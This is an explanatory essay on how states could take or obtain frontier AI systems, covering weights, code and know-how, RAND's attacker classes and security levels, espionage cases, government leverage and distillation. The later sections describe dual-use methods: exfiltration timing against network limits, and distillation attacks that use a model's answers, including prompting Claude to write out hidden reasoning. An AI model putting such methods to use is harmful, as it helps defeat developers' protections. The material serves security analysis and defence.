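# How governments could obtain or take control of advanced AI systems

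## What a government would have to obtain

Private companies build most frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them and sometimes subsidise them. Some officials and analysts want governments to go further, because the same systems that write software and answer questions for the public can also find security holes in computer networks, sift intelligence and help plan military operations.

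How much a government gains depends on which parts of the system it obtains. Most of what a model learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large file of numbers. The source code consists of the human-written programs that train the model, run it and connect it to other software. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how, many of them unpublished, that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A developer also needs training data and compute, meaning processing hardware and running time on it. Its staff have tacit knowledge, skill gained through practice that documents never fully convey.

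### Why the source code is not the system

Someone who steals the source code of ordinary software, such as a word processor, can compile it on a laptop within an hour and have a working program that is easy to alter. Stealing an AI laboratory's source code would yield much less.

A language model turns a passage of text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights across many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. At the start of training the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training, on human ratings or on problems with checkable answers, adjust the same weights again. Nearly everything the model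 can do comes from running this training procedure, which programmers wrote.

A government that held only a laboratory's entire code repository could use it to create an untrained model with no useful abilities. To match the original model's ability, it would have to repeat the training with its own chips and data, and with engineers who could rescue a run that goes wrong. Even a successful run would produce a similar but not identical model, because the random starting point and many small choices would differ.

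The cost of that repetition is hard to estimate. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which was competitive with much more expensive American systems, but that figure excludes earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, reports that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A state with the finished recipe could skip many of the experiments, but it would still have to pay for the training run and have somewhere to do it.

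The code still has some value because it contains many of the laboratory's insights, which could save years for a state that already trains large models. Scaffolding, the software outside the weights that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work, can also get noticeably better results from the same model.

Stolen weights are useful much sooner than stolen insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an adversary with the weight file can run the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose) with no research of its own, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Running the weights takes some code, but usually not much. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, typically publish a short description of the model's structure with the file, and free software can use the two to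 run the model. A thief without that description could probably work out much of it from the file, unless the laboratory had used a very unusual design.

| Part | What a state could do with it alone | What it would still need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Run the model as it stands, fine-tune it, strip out its safeguards | Chips to run it on; the means to build a successor |
| Source code | Study the design; start a training run from random weights | Chips, data, staff and months of training |
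| Algorithmic insights | Improve the models it already trains | Chips, data and staff able to apply them |
| Training data | Search the data; train a model of its own design | Chips, a training recipe and staff |
| Compute | Train or run any model it can get, including open-weight ones; deny capacity to others | A strong model, or the knowledge to make one |
| Staff | Rebuild a comparable system over time, if they are willing | Chips, data and time |

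All the other parts need chips to be of use, so a government with large data centres gains far more from the same stolen file than one without them. Staff differ from the other parts because they can resign, emigrate or work slowly, whereas a state can copy a file without anyone's agreement.

### A one-terabyte model

Some arithmetic helps with the sizes. Take a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and let each one occupy one byte of storage:

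$$10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1\ \text{terabyte}$$

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. At two bytes per parameter it takes up two terabytes, and at half a byte it takes up 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. One trillion is an assumption, since the leading American laboratories mostly keep the sizes of their models secret. It is a realistic one, because Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about that many parameters.

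To run the model at a useful speed, a government would also need enough chips to hold all the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for the one-terabyte model, with 128 gigabytes left over for the text it is working on. One such server could run the model for a small group of users, but an army or a civil service would need a great many.

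The source code is far smaller than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines. At 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, the code would take up two megabytes, or 1/500,000 the size of the weights. This ratio gives some idea of how little of the finished system people wrote by hand, though size is a poor measure of ability and a small file is easier to steal.

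### Ownership, custody and the right to decide

Possession is only part of control. Ownership is legal title to a company or its assets. Custody is physical possession of the weights on hardware that the holder controls. Decision rights are the powers to decide who holds a system, who may use it and for what purposes, when it is released, and what is built next.

Possession, ownership, the right to use something and control over it are often held separately. A thief possesses stolen goods without owning them. A cloud company may have a laboratory's weights on its machines but no right to use them as it likes. A government with a minority shareholding, like the one the US government took in the chipmaker Intel, owns part of a firm without necessarily choosing what the firm makes.

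The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes two American disputes in 2026 over who decides how AI models are used and made available. Anthropic had already put its model Claude into classified government environments and had prohibited its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had access to the model but reportedly objected to a supplier's power to rule out lawful uses. Later, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public model that Anthropic had judged ready for release. The government believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. It did not need shares in Anthropic or a copy of the weights to impose the restriction.

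The Cairo Review concludes from these cases that the contest has moved from ownership to authority. That is one commentator's reading, written within weeks of events whose details remain classified or disputed. But it describes a plausible sequence for the United States, starting with reporting duties and model evaluations, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, then classified development and government priority over computing capacity. The state would gradually gain decision rights while shareholders kept their ownership. An outright takeover would become a serious option only if those measures fell short or a crisis intervened.

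"State capture of AI development" here means a government acquiring the main decision rights over frontier AI, with or without ownership. Political scientists generally use "state capture" for nearly the reverse, in which companies control the state. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), a World Bank paper by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann on the formerly communist economies of Europe and Central Asia, gave this older sense its standard form. It defines captor firms as those that shape laws, decrees and regulations through illicit private payments to public officials. Both kinds of capture could happen at once, if a government directed a laboratory's releases while the laboratory bought itself favourable rules.

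A state can acquire an AI system, or rights over it, in seven ways. It can steal the weights, the code or the know-how. It can copy a system by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers until it gains some of the same abilities. It can buy access through a contract or a licence. It can order a company to supply its model. It can order a company to withhold a model from some or all customers, which gives the state a say over release but not the model itself. It can take ownership by buying shares or by nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to the state. Or it can start its own programme and hire or conscript what it lacks.

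### The expectation that states would step in

Writers on advanced AI expected governments to use these routes long before there was much advanced AI to take. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group in California, began from a dispute over regulation. Some authors wanted rules to slow the development of human-level software, and others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such rules, as it had frustrated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails.

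Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the case for state control in an extended abstract. An "intelligence explosion" is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do AI research and design better successors, greatly speeding up progress. In an ordinary arms race a small lead matters little, since a country with slightly older weapons can still deter its rival. In an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind might be many technological generations behind in capability. If research ran ten times as fast as before, for example, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leading power might then be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. States that feared such power in a rival's hands, or wanted it for themselves, would have strong reasons to bring any system capable of starting the process under government control.

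One argument that a state could reach an intelligence explosion well before the next rests on the gaps of several years between the first nuclear tests of five states, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The dates also show how much a state's route to the technology matters. The Soviet test of 1949 drew on extensive espionage inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the British test of 1952 drew on formal participation in it.

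The argument requires progress to accelerate greatly and the leader's advances to accumulate faster than they spread. Shulman and Armstrong treated the second condition as an open question. They also saw dangers in the race itself, because a hurried project could cause an accidental catastrophe that harmed everyone, while only one side would get the benefits of winning. They thought an AI treaty would be worth more than a nuclear one but harder to verify, since AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not rare materials.

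The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this expectation to a much wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their own territory that they believed was close to a breakthrough. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy those it could not acquire. He also distinguished the people who engineer a system from those who control whether, how and when it is built. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the military and, above it, the elected government made the decisions.

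Bostrom did not think state action was certain, because intelligence agencies might miss the signs, industry might lobby against interference, and political leaders might ignore good advice. It took an extraordinary effort by a few physicists to get the Manhattan Project started, and Roosevelt remained sceptical of it even at full scale. Frontier training now takes data centres that a government can find from their electricity use alone, so the leading projects are easier to monitor than Bostrom expected when he assumed that AI research needed only a personal computer.

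Carrigan (2023) raised a different objection in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. He called Bostrom's claim that a sufficiently advanced project could be "promptly nationalized" politically naive, mainly because it assumed that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security apparatus. The disputes of 2026 partly support him. Anthropic's model was already in classified systems when the company and the Pentagon began disputing its use, which is a different situation from an agency discovering a private project and seizing it.

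The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* shares Bostrom's general view. It cites Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, as saying that governments would probably commit more resources than any private company once they became serious about superhuman AI. According to the essay, private AI could escape nationalisation if a breakthrough came too suddenly for anyone to react, if the developers stayed hidden, or if they moved to a country that would protect them. Hiding has become the least likely of the three because AI data centres are so large.

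By the mid-2020s the expectation had turned into proposals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government-led effort in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites as evidence of growing demand for state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a version under Washington's direct control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether the government would centralise all frontier development in the country or back a single company. Full centralisation would give the state custody and most of the decision rights, while a favoured company could keep its weights, its staff and considerable bargaining power.

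## Stealing weights, code and know-how

A government with no authority over a foreign AI laboratory, and nothing to offer that the laboratory would accept, can still try to steal from it. Intelligence services have stolen from weapons programmes and technology companies for decades, and an AI laboratory keeps most of what is worth stealing on computers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out how someone might steal a model's weight file and what could stop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same method to algorithmic insights, which are much harder to guard.

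### Five classes of attacker

For the 2024 study, RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government information security specialists and two experts on insider threats. To give companies and officials a common way to discuss how secure a laboratory is, they put attackers and defences on matching scales. The operational capacity scale, from OC1 to OC5, describes the skill, time and money behind an attack.

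| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
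| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the defences a laboratory would need against the attacker class with the same number. The wording is more cautious at the higher levels. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

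A single country can run operations of different classes. The strongest cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the risk to a laboratory depends partly on how highly a government prioritizes AI. Shulman and Armstrong argued that officials might believe a lead of a few months could decide a contest between great powers. If officials did believe this, the leading laboratories would probably be among their top targets.

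OC3 includes both criminal gangs and single employees who have little money but a lot of access. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same. An employee secretly working for a foreign service fits the table less neatly, because they would have an insider's access and a state's resources.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Several categories cover ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code or misusing someone's valid credentials. Others cover compromised suppliers, physical entry to buildings, eavesdropping and weaknesses specific to AI software. The human intelligence category, which means working through people, includes bribery, extortion and placing a job candidate inside the company. RAND found real-world examples of nearly all 38, though not necessarily against AI laboratories.

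The experts also scored how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed at each attack against an average technology company with basic defences. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker nearer to the weights. The scores are not the odds of a complete theft, which would usually take several attacks in sequence. The experts scored eight of the 38 attack vectors as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A laboratory that prepared only for criminals might have no specific defence against these eight.

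The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers that matter most here. RAND warned that the estimates could easily be too low. Most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

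### Why know-how is harder to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights, of which they count 38 as inherited from the earlier study and six as new. The new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of a person in conversation) and tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away. They also merged, dropped and split some of the older entries.

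| Category | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
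| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

The four categories of conventional hacking shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the other five grew from 23 to 34. This growth is consistent with what experts told the researchers, though a longer list does not prove a greater danger. Twenty experts took part in the study in May 2025, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco. They rated human intelligence, and exploiting weaknesses in the laboratory's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers of every class, including the amateur with $1,000. These attacks need little skill because they exploit mistakes, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference or a departing researcher taking ideas to the next job.

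That rating warrants some caution because each expert gave only a yes-or-no answer on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means most raters thought the attack could work, but they did not estimate how often it would. The panel also leaned heavily towards security specialists, and only one member listed AI research as a field of expertise.

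The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At the second of their five levels, staff informally share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments, with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements, and a programme to watch for insider threats. The fourth separates the compartments with encryption, so that a planted employee could reach only one area of research. The fifth requires isolated, shielded buildings, travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site, and a rule that nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

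Those rules would greatly hinder AI research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly accepted that strong security was necessary against states and would have major drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them for a particular company. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential.

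### Copying times

The difference between the two targets shows up clearly in how long they take to copy. Suppose an attacker has reached the one-terabyte weight file from the earlier example and is sending it out over a network. One terabyte is eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a speed many offices have, the transfer takes

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{hours}$$

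and at ten megabits per second it takes

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 9.3\ \text{days}$$

A laboratory can protect weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. A theft that takes 2.2 hours could be finished while the security team sleeps, but one that takes nine days, as it would under a limit of ten megabits per second, gives the team a fair chance of noticing. The limit need not get in the way of ordinary work, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If a server sends 1,000 users 50 fragments of text per second each, at four bytes per fragment, it sends 200 kilobytes (1.6 megabits) per second, about a sixth of the limit.

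Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. It expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. RAND notes that most staff don't need to read the whole file to use a model, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that lets people run the model but not copy it.

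Limits on outgoing data have weaknesses even for protecting weights. If a large developer's models produce a trillion fragments of text a day, they send out four terabytes, four times the size of the file in this example. A company-wide cap high enough to allow that traffic would also let the file out, so the developer would have to limit each group of machines separately and check that the outgoing data consists of answers. Network limits also don't stop anyone from carrying the weights out of the building on a portable drive.

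The same limit on outgoing traffic does almost nothing to protect an insight. A 2,000-word description of a new training technique takes up about 12 kilobytes, which a ten-megabit-per-second connection can send in about a hundredth of a second. To stretch that to nine days, the laboratory would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about one bit every eight seconds, and no one could send an email. Even if the laboratory banned all outgoing traffic, someone could read the description aloud in about 13 minutes. Participants in the 2025 workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which lets a language model weigh the relevance of each earlier word, could leak through an overheard phone call.

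Source code is harder to protect than weights but easier than know-how. Limiting the speed of outgoing data does not help, because a two-megabyte training program would still leave in under two seconds. But a laboratory can restrict who opens the files, record each copy and look for unusual behaviour, which it cannot do with what a researcher remembers.

### The cases so far

The public cases have mostly involved know-how. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files from Google's network to a personal account. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Published descriptions of the theft do not mention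 model weights. In the terms of RAND's two studies, Ding took insights about how to build and run compute.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the offence of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the jury found that he had taken more than 2,000 pages, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he ruled that no rational jury could conclude beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

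The timing of the evidence helps explain the ruling. Ding discussed a senior post with a Chinese start-up while he was copying files. He founded his own Chinese company in 2023, but he applied to a Chinese government talent programme only late that year, months after the last upload. In the application he wrote that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure to an international standard. If an engineer takes secrets for his own profit and later offers the state a share of the benefit, a court that considers his intentions when he copied the files may not find a foreign government involved.

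The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the usual range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic and brazen" theft. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions are an executive decision and need no criminal verdict, so they do not change the judge's finding about espionage.

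In July 2024, The New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and because no customer or partner information had been taken. No government is known to have been involved, but outsiders cannot judge whether the executives were right about the hacker. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, told the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep foreign states from stealing its secrets. The 2026 RAND study later treated staff conversations like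 those the hacker took as a central weakness.

In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices on 30 September 2026. The company identified a suspect, partly by using its own models to investigate the device, and called in the FBI. On 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer and permanent US resident who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

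The charge is narrower than the suspicions around it. In court filings, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from September, many of which may have touched on trade secrets. They said he had sorted and transcribed recordings, uploaded some to an online storage service, and kept a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reports their claim that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government during this time. According to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, one contact was a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project, and the Saudi consulate offered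 to pay his entire bond.

His lawyers deny that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and say he has no covert ties to its government. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Days later they told it they had found trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked for his return to custody, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave 3 December as the hearing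 date. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. In the published reports, prosecutors have not named a state as the sponsor of the recordings, and unless they bring further charges the question may never come up at trial.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing frontier weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counted one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks started with people who had legitimate access to a copy outside the developer's own systems, and every additional copy gives a state another possible target.

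The lack of a confirmed state theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. The developer might not know about the theft, or might not disclose it, as OpenAI did not disclose the 2023 intrusion. Google, which now builds frontier models, announced in 2010 that attackers based in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. But states may have judged a difficult theft unnecessary, because they can get part of the benefit more easily by distillation or by downloading an open-weight model.

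### What developers say about their own security

Few developers place themselves on RAND's scale. Anthropic was fairly specific about its security in May 2025, when it applied its "ASL-3" protections to a new model. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders and broad, untargeted state hacking. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have, or can obtain, persistent access to systems that handle the weights. This is close to RAND's SL3 but weaker on insiders, and Anthropic does not claim that it meets SL4.

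The exclusion of insiders was partly new. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its requirement about employees only days before announcing that it had met the standard. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it is far harder to guard against the people who run the systems than against everyone else. But Ding and Alfozan were both employees, and a foreign intelligence service seeking access would look at such people first.

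Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were targets for future models, and the framework did not state what level Google had already reached. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed the kinds of security control it expected for more dangerous models, without a RAND level. xAI's framework of the same year aimed to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which excludes states.

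Outside checks on developers' security are limited. Auditors certify large developers against general standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which test whether a company has sensible controls and follows them. Passing is weak evidence that the company could withstand a thousand-person operation by a foreign intelligence service. RAND's security levels cannot fill the gap by themselves, because the researchers wrote them as benchmarks for comparison, not as a complete standard with a compliance regime. Even Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

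*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, gave its fictional leading American laboratory security of about SL2 and described defences against states as barely on the horizon. This was informed guesswork, but it is consistent with what real companies have published, since none of the statements described here claims protection against a determined state.

### Help from the home state

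A laboratory that wanted such protection would probably need some help from its own government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the fourth and fifth levels may be out of reach without it, and they advise companies that might need those levels to start talking to the national security community years ahead. Isolated, shielded buildings need specialised construction and often official accreditation. Staff need the kind of vetting governments do for secret work. Someone has to check that hardware suppliers have not been compromised, and intelligence agencies usually know more than companies about who is trying to compromise them. In the Alfozan case, OpenAI could find the device and dismiss the employee, but only the government could search his home, read his phone and detain him.

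Each kind of help can give the government some say in return. If everyone who works on a model needs a security clearance, the government decides who may work on it and can later withdraw its approval. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and so ended his part in government nuclear work. Rules about foreign ownership can go further. An American company that does classified work but has a foreign parent may have to give voting control to US citizens whom the government approves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted investment from Gulf state funds, so a similar rule for frontier laboratories could affect who finances them. A laboratory could give up several decision rights while protecting its weights, even if no one proposed nationalising it.

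The opposing view is that governments can help protect companies without controlling them, and there is good evidence for it. Britain's National Protective Security Authority advises companies on espionage without gaining any say in what they sell. Federal agencies warn American banks and power companies about foreign hackers, and those companies remain private. Defence contractors have worked under strict secrecy rules for generations while still belonging to their shareholders and selling to other customers. RAND's fifth security level allows for "an equivalent verification process" in place of government clearances, so private or independent bodies might even do the vetting.

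Government security help brings more control when a laboratory cannot work without it. A company can accept a warning about a hacking group, or an offer to test its defences, and owe nothing afterwards. But if its work depends on security clearances or an accredited building, the government can stop the work by withdrawing its approval. Legislators could reduce that power by, for example, giving people a right to appeal against a refused clearance, or by assigning the vetting to a body that has no role in deciding how anyone uses the model. The comparison with contractors is also imperfect, because contractors accept the rules in order to handle the government's secrets, whereas a frontier laboratory would be asking the government to guard the laboratory's secrets. It is unclear what officials would want in exchange.

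RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that has to work in secret. It warns only briefly that laboratories will have a significantly harder time protecting their weights in countries where intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Its list of 38 attack vectors includes both an armed break-in and a military takeover. A government that had helped to design a laboratory's defences would also know those defences well.

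## Copying a system through its outputs

A customer who buys access to a model can save its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a weight file, but they do not help against distillation, because the copier takes only the answers the company is selling. The copier never holds the original weights and ends up with a different model.

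Developers first used distillation to shrink their own models. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to a 2006 proposal for training one small model to mimic a large group of models. The standard version comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

### Matching probabilities

A language model's probabilities for the next fragment of text, or token, start out as scores. Take the words "She poured the milk into the", and suppose that a large model, the teacher, scores "cup" at 6, "bowl" at 4 and "bath" at 1, with nothing else in contention. The conversion is

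$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_k$ is the score of option $k$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At $T=2$ they are 69%, 25% and 6%.

Ordinary training text contains only the word its author wrote, such as "cup". The teacher's probabilities also show that "bowl" was a reasonable choice and "bath" an odd one. A higher temperature makes the smaller probabilities large enough to learn from. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the equivalent argument for images. If a teacher gives several labels a high probability, the picture probably lies near the boundary between them, which a single correct label would not show.

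The student, usually a smaller model, converts its own scores in the same way. Training then reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the student's, and $y$ gives the correct answer a probability of 1. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a given $p$ is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, the second pulls it towards the correct answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about $T^2$, so Hinton and his co-authors multiplied that term by $T^2$ to keep the balance steady as the temperature changes. They kept the second term because a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly,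 and it helps if its mistakes lean towards the correct answer.

### Working from text alone

That calculation needs the teacher's scores. A developer has them for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls distillation that uses these scores "white-box." The seller of a closed model normally returns little besides text, so an outsider has to use black-box distillation, which doesn't need the scores.

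The outsider sends the teacher a large number of prompts, throws out the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. For a prompt $c$ and an answer made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the error to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which is the ordinary training error, with the teacher's answer in place of human writing. Each token in the answer is one draw from the teacher's probabilities. If the copier kept every answer, the average of this error over many draws would approach the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution at $T=1$. So a paying customer can approximate the first term of the original method, at the price of many more queries. In the milk example, the customer would need about 170 draws to see "bath" once.

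Copiers also have the teacher model grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude do this using a rubric. A developer can use the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour those that score well. Other prompts had Claude write tens of thousands of distinct tasks for training a student model.

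### What passes to the student

Style is the easiest thing to copy from a system's outputs. A model can learn to sound confident about chemistry from a few thousand answers without learning much chemistry. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The same year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the small models had closed little of the gap except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

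A model that already has broad knowledge can learn narrow skills well from another model's outputs. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times, found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A Berkeley laboratory spent under $450 training a reasoning model called Sky-T1, which Quanta Magazine reports did about as well as a much larger open-source model. Both groups started from existing models, and these figures leave out the cost of building them.

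The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. For a hard programming bug, the final answer gives the student a corrected line of code, while the trace shows which explanations the teacher tried, how it tested them and where it backtracked. The student learns to predict each of those steps. Developers often hide the full trace for this reason. Anthropic says DeepSeek got round this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step.

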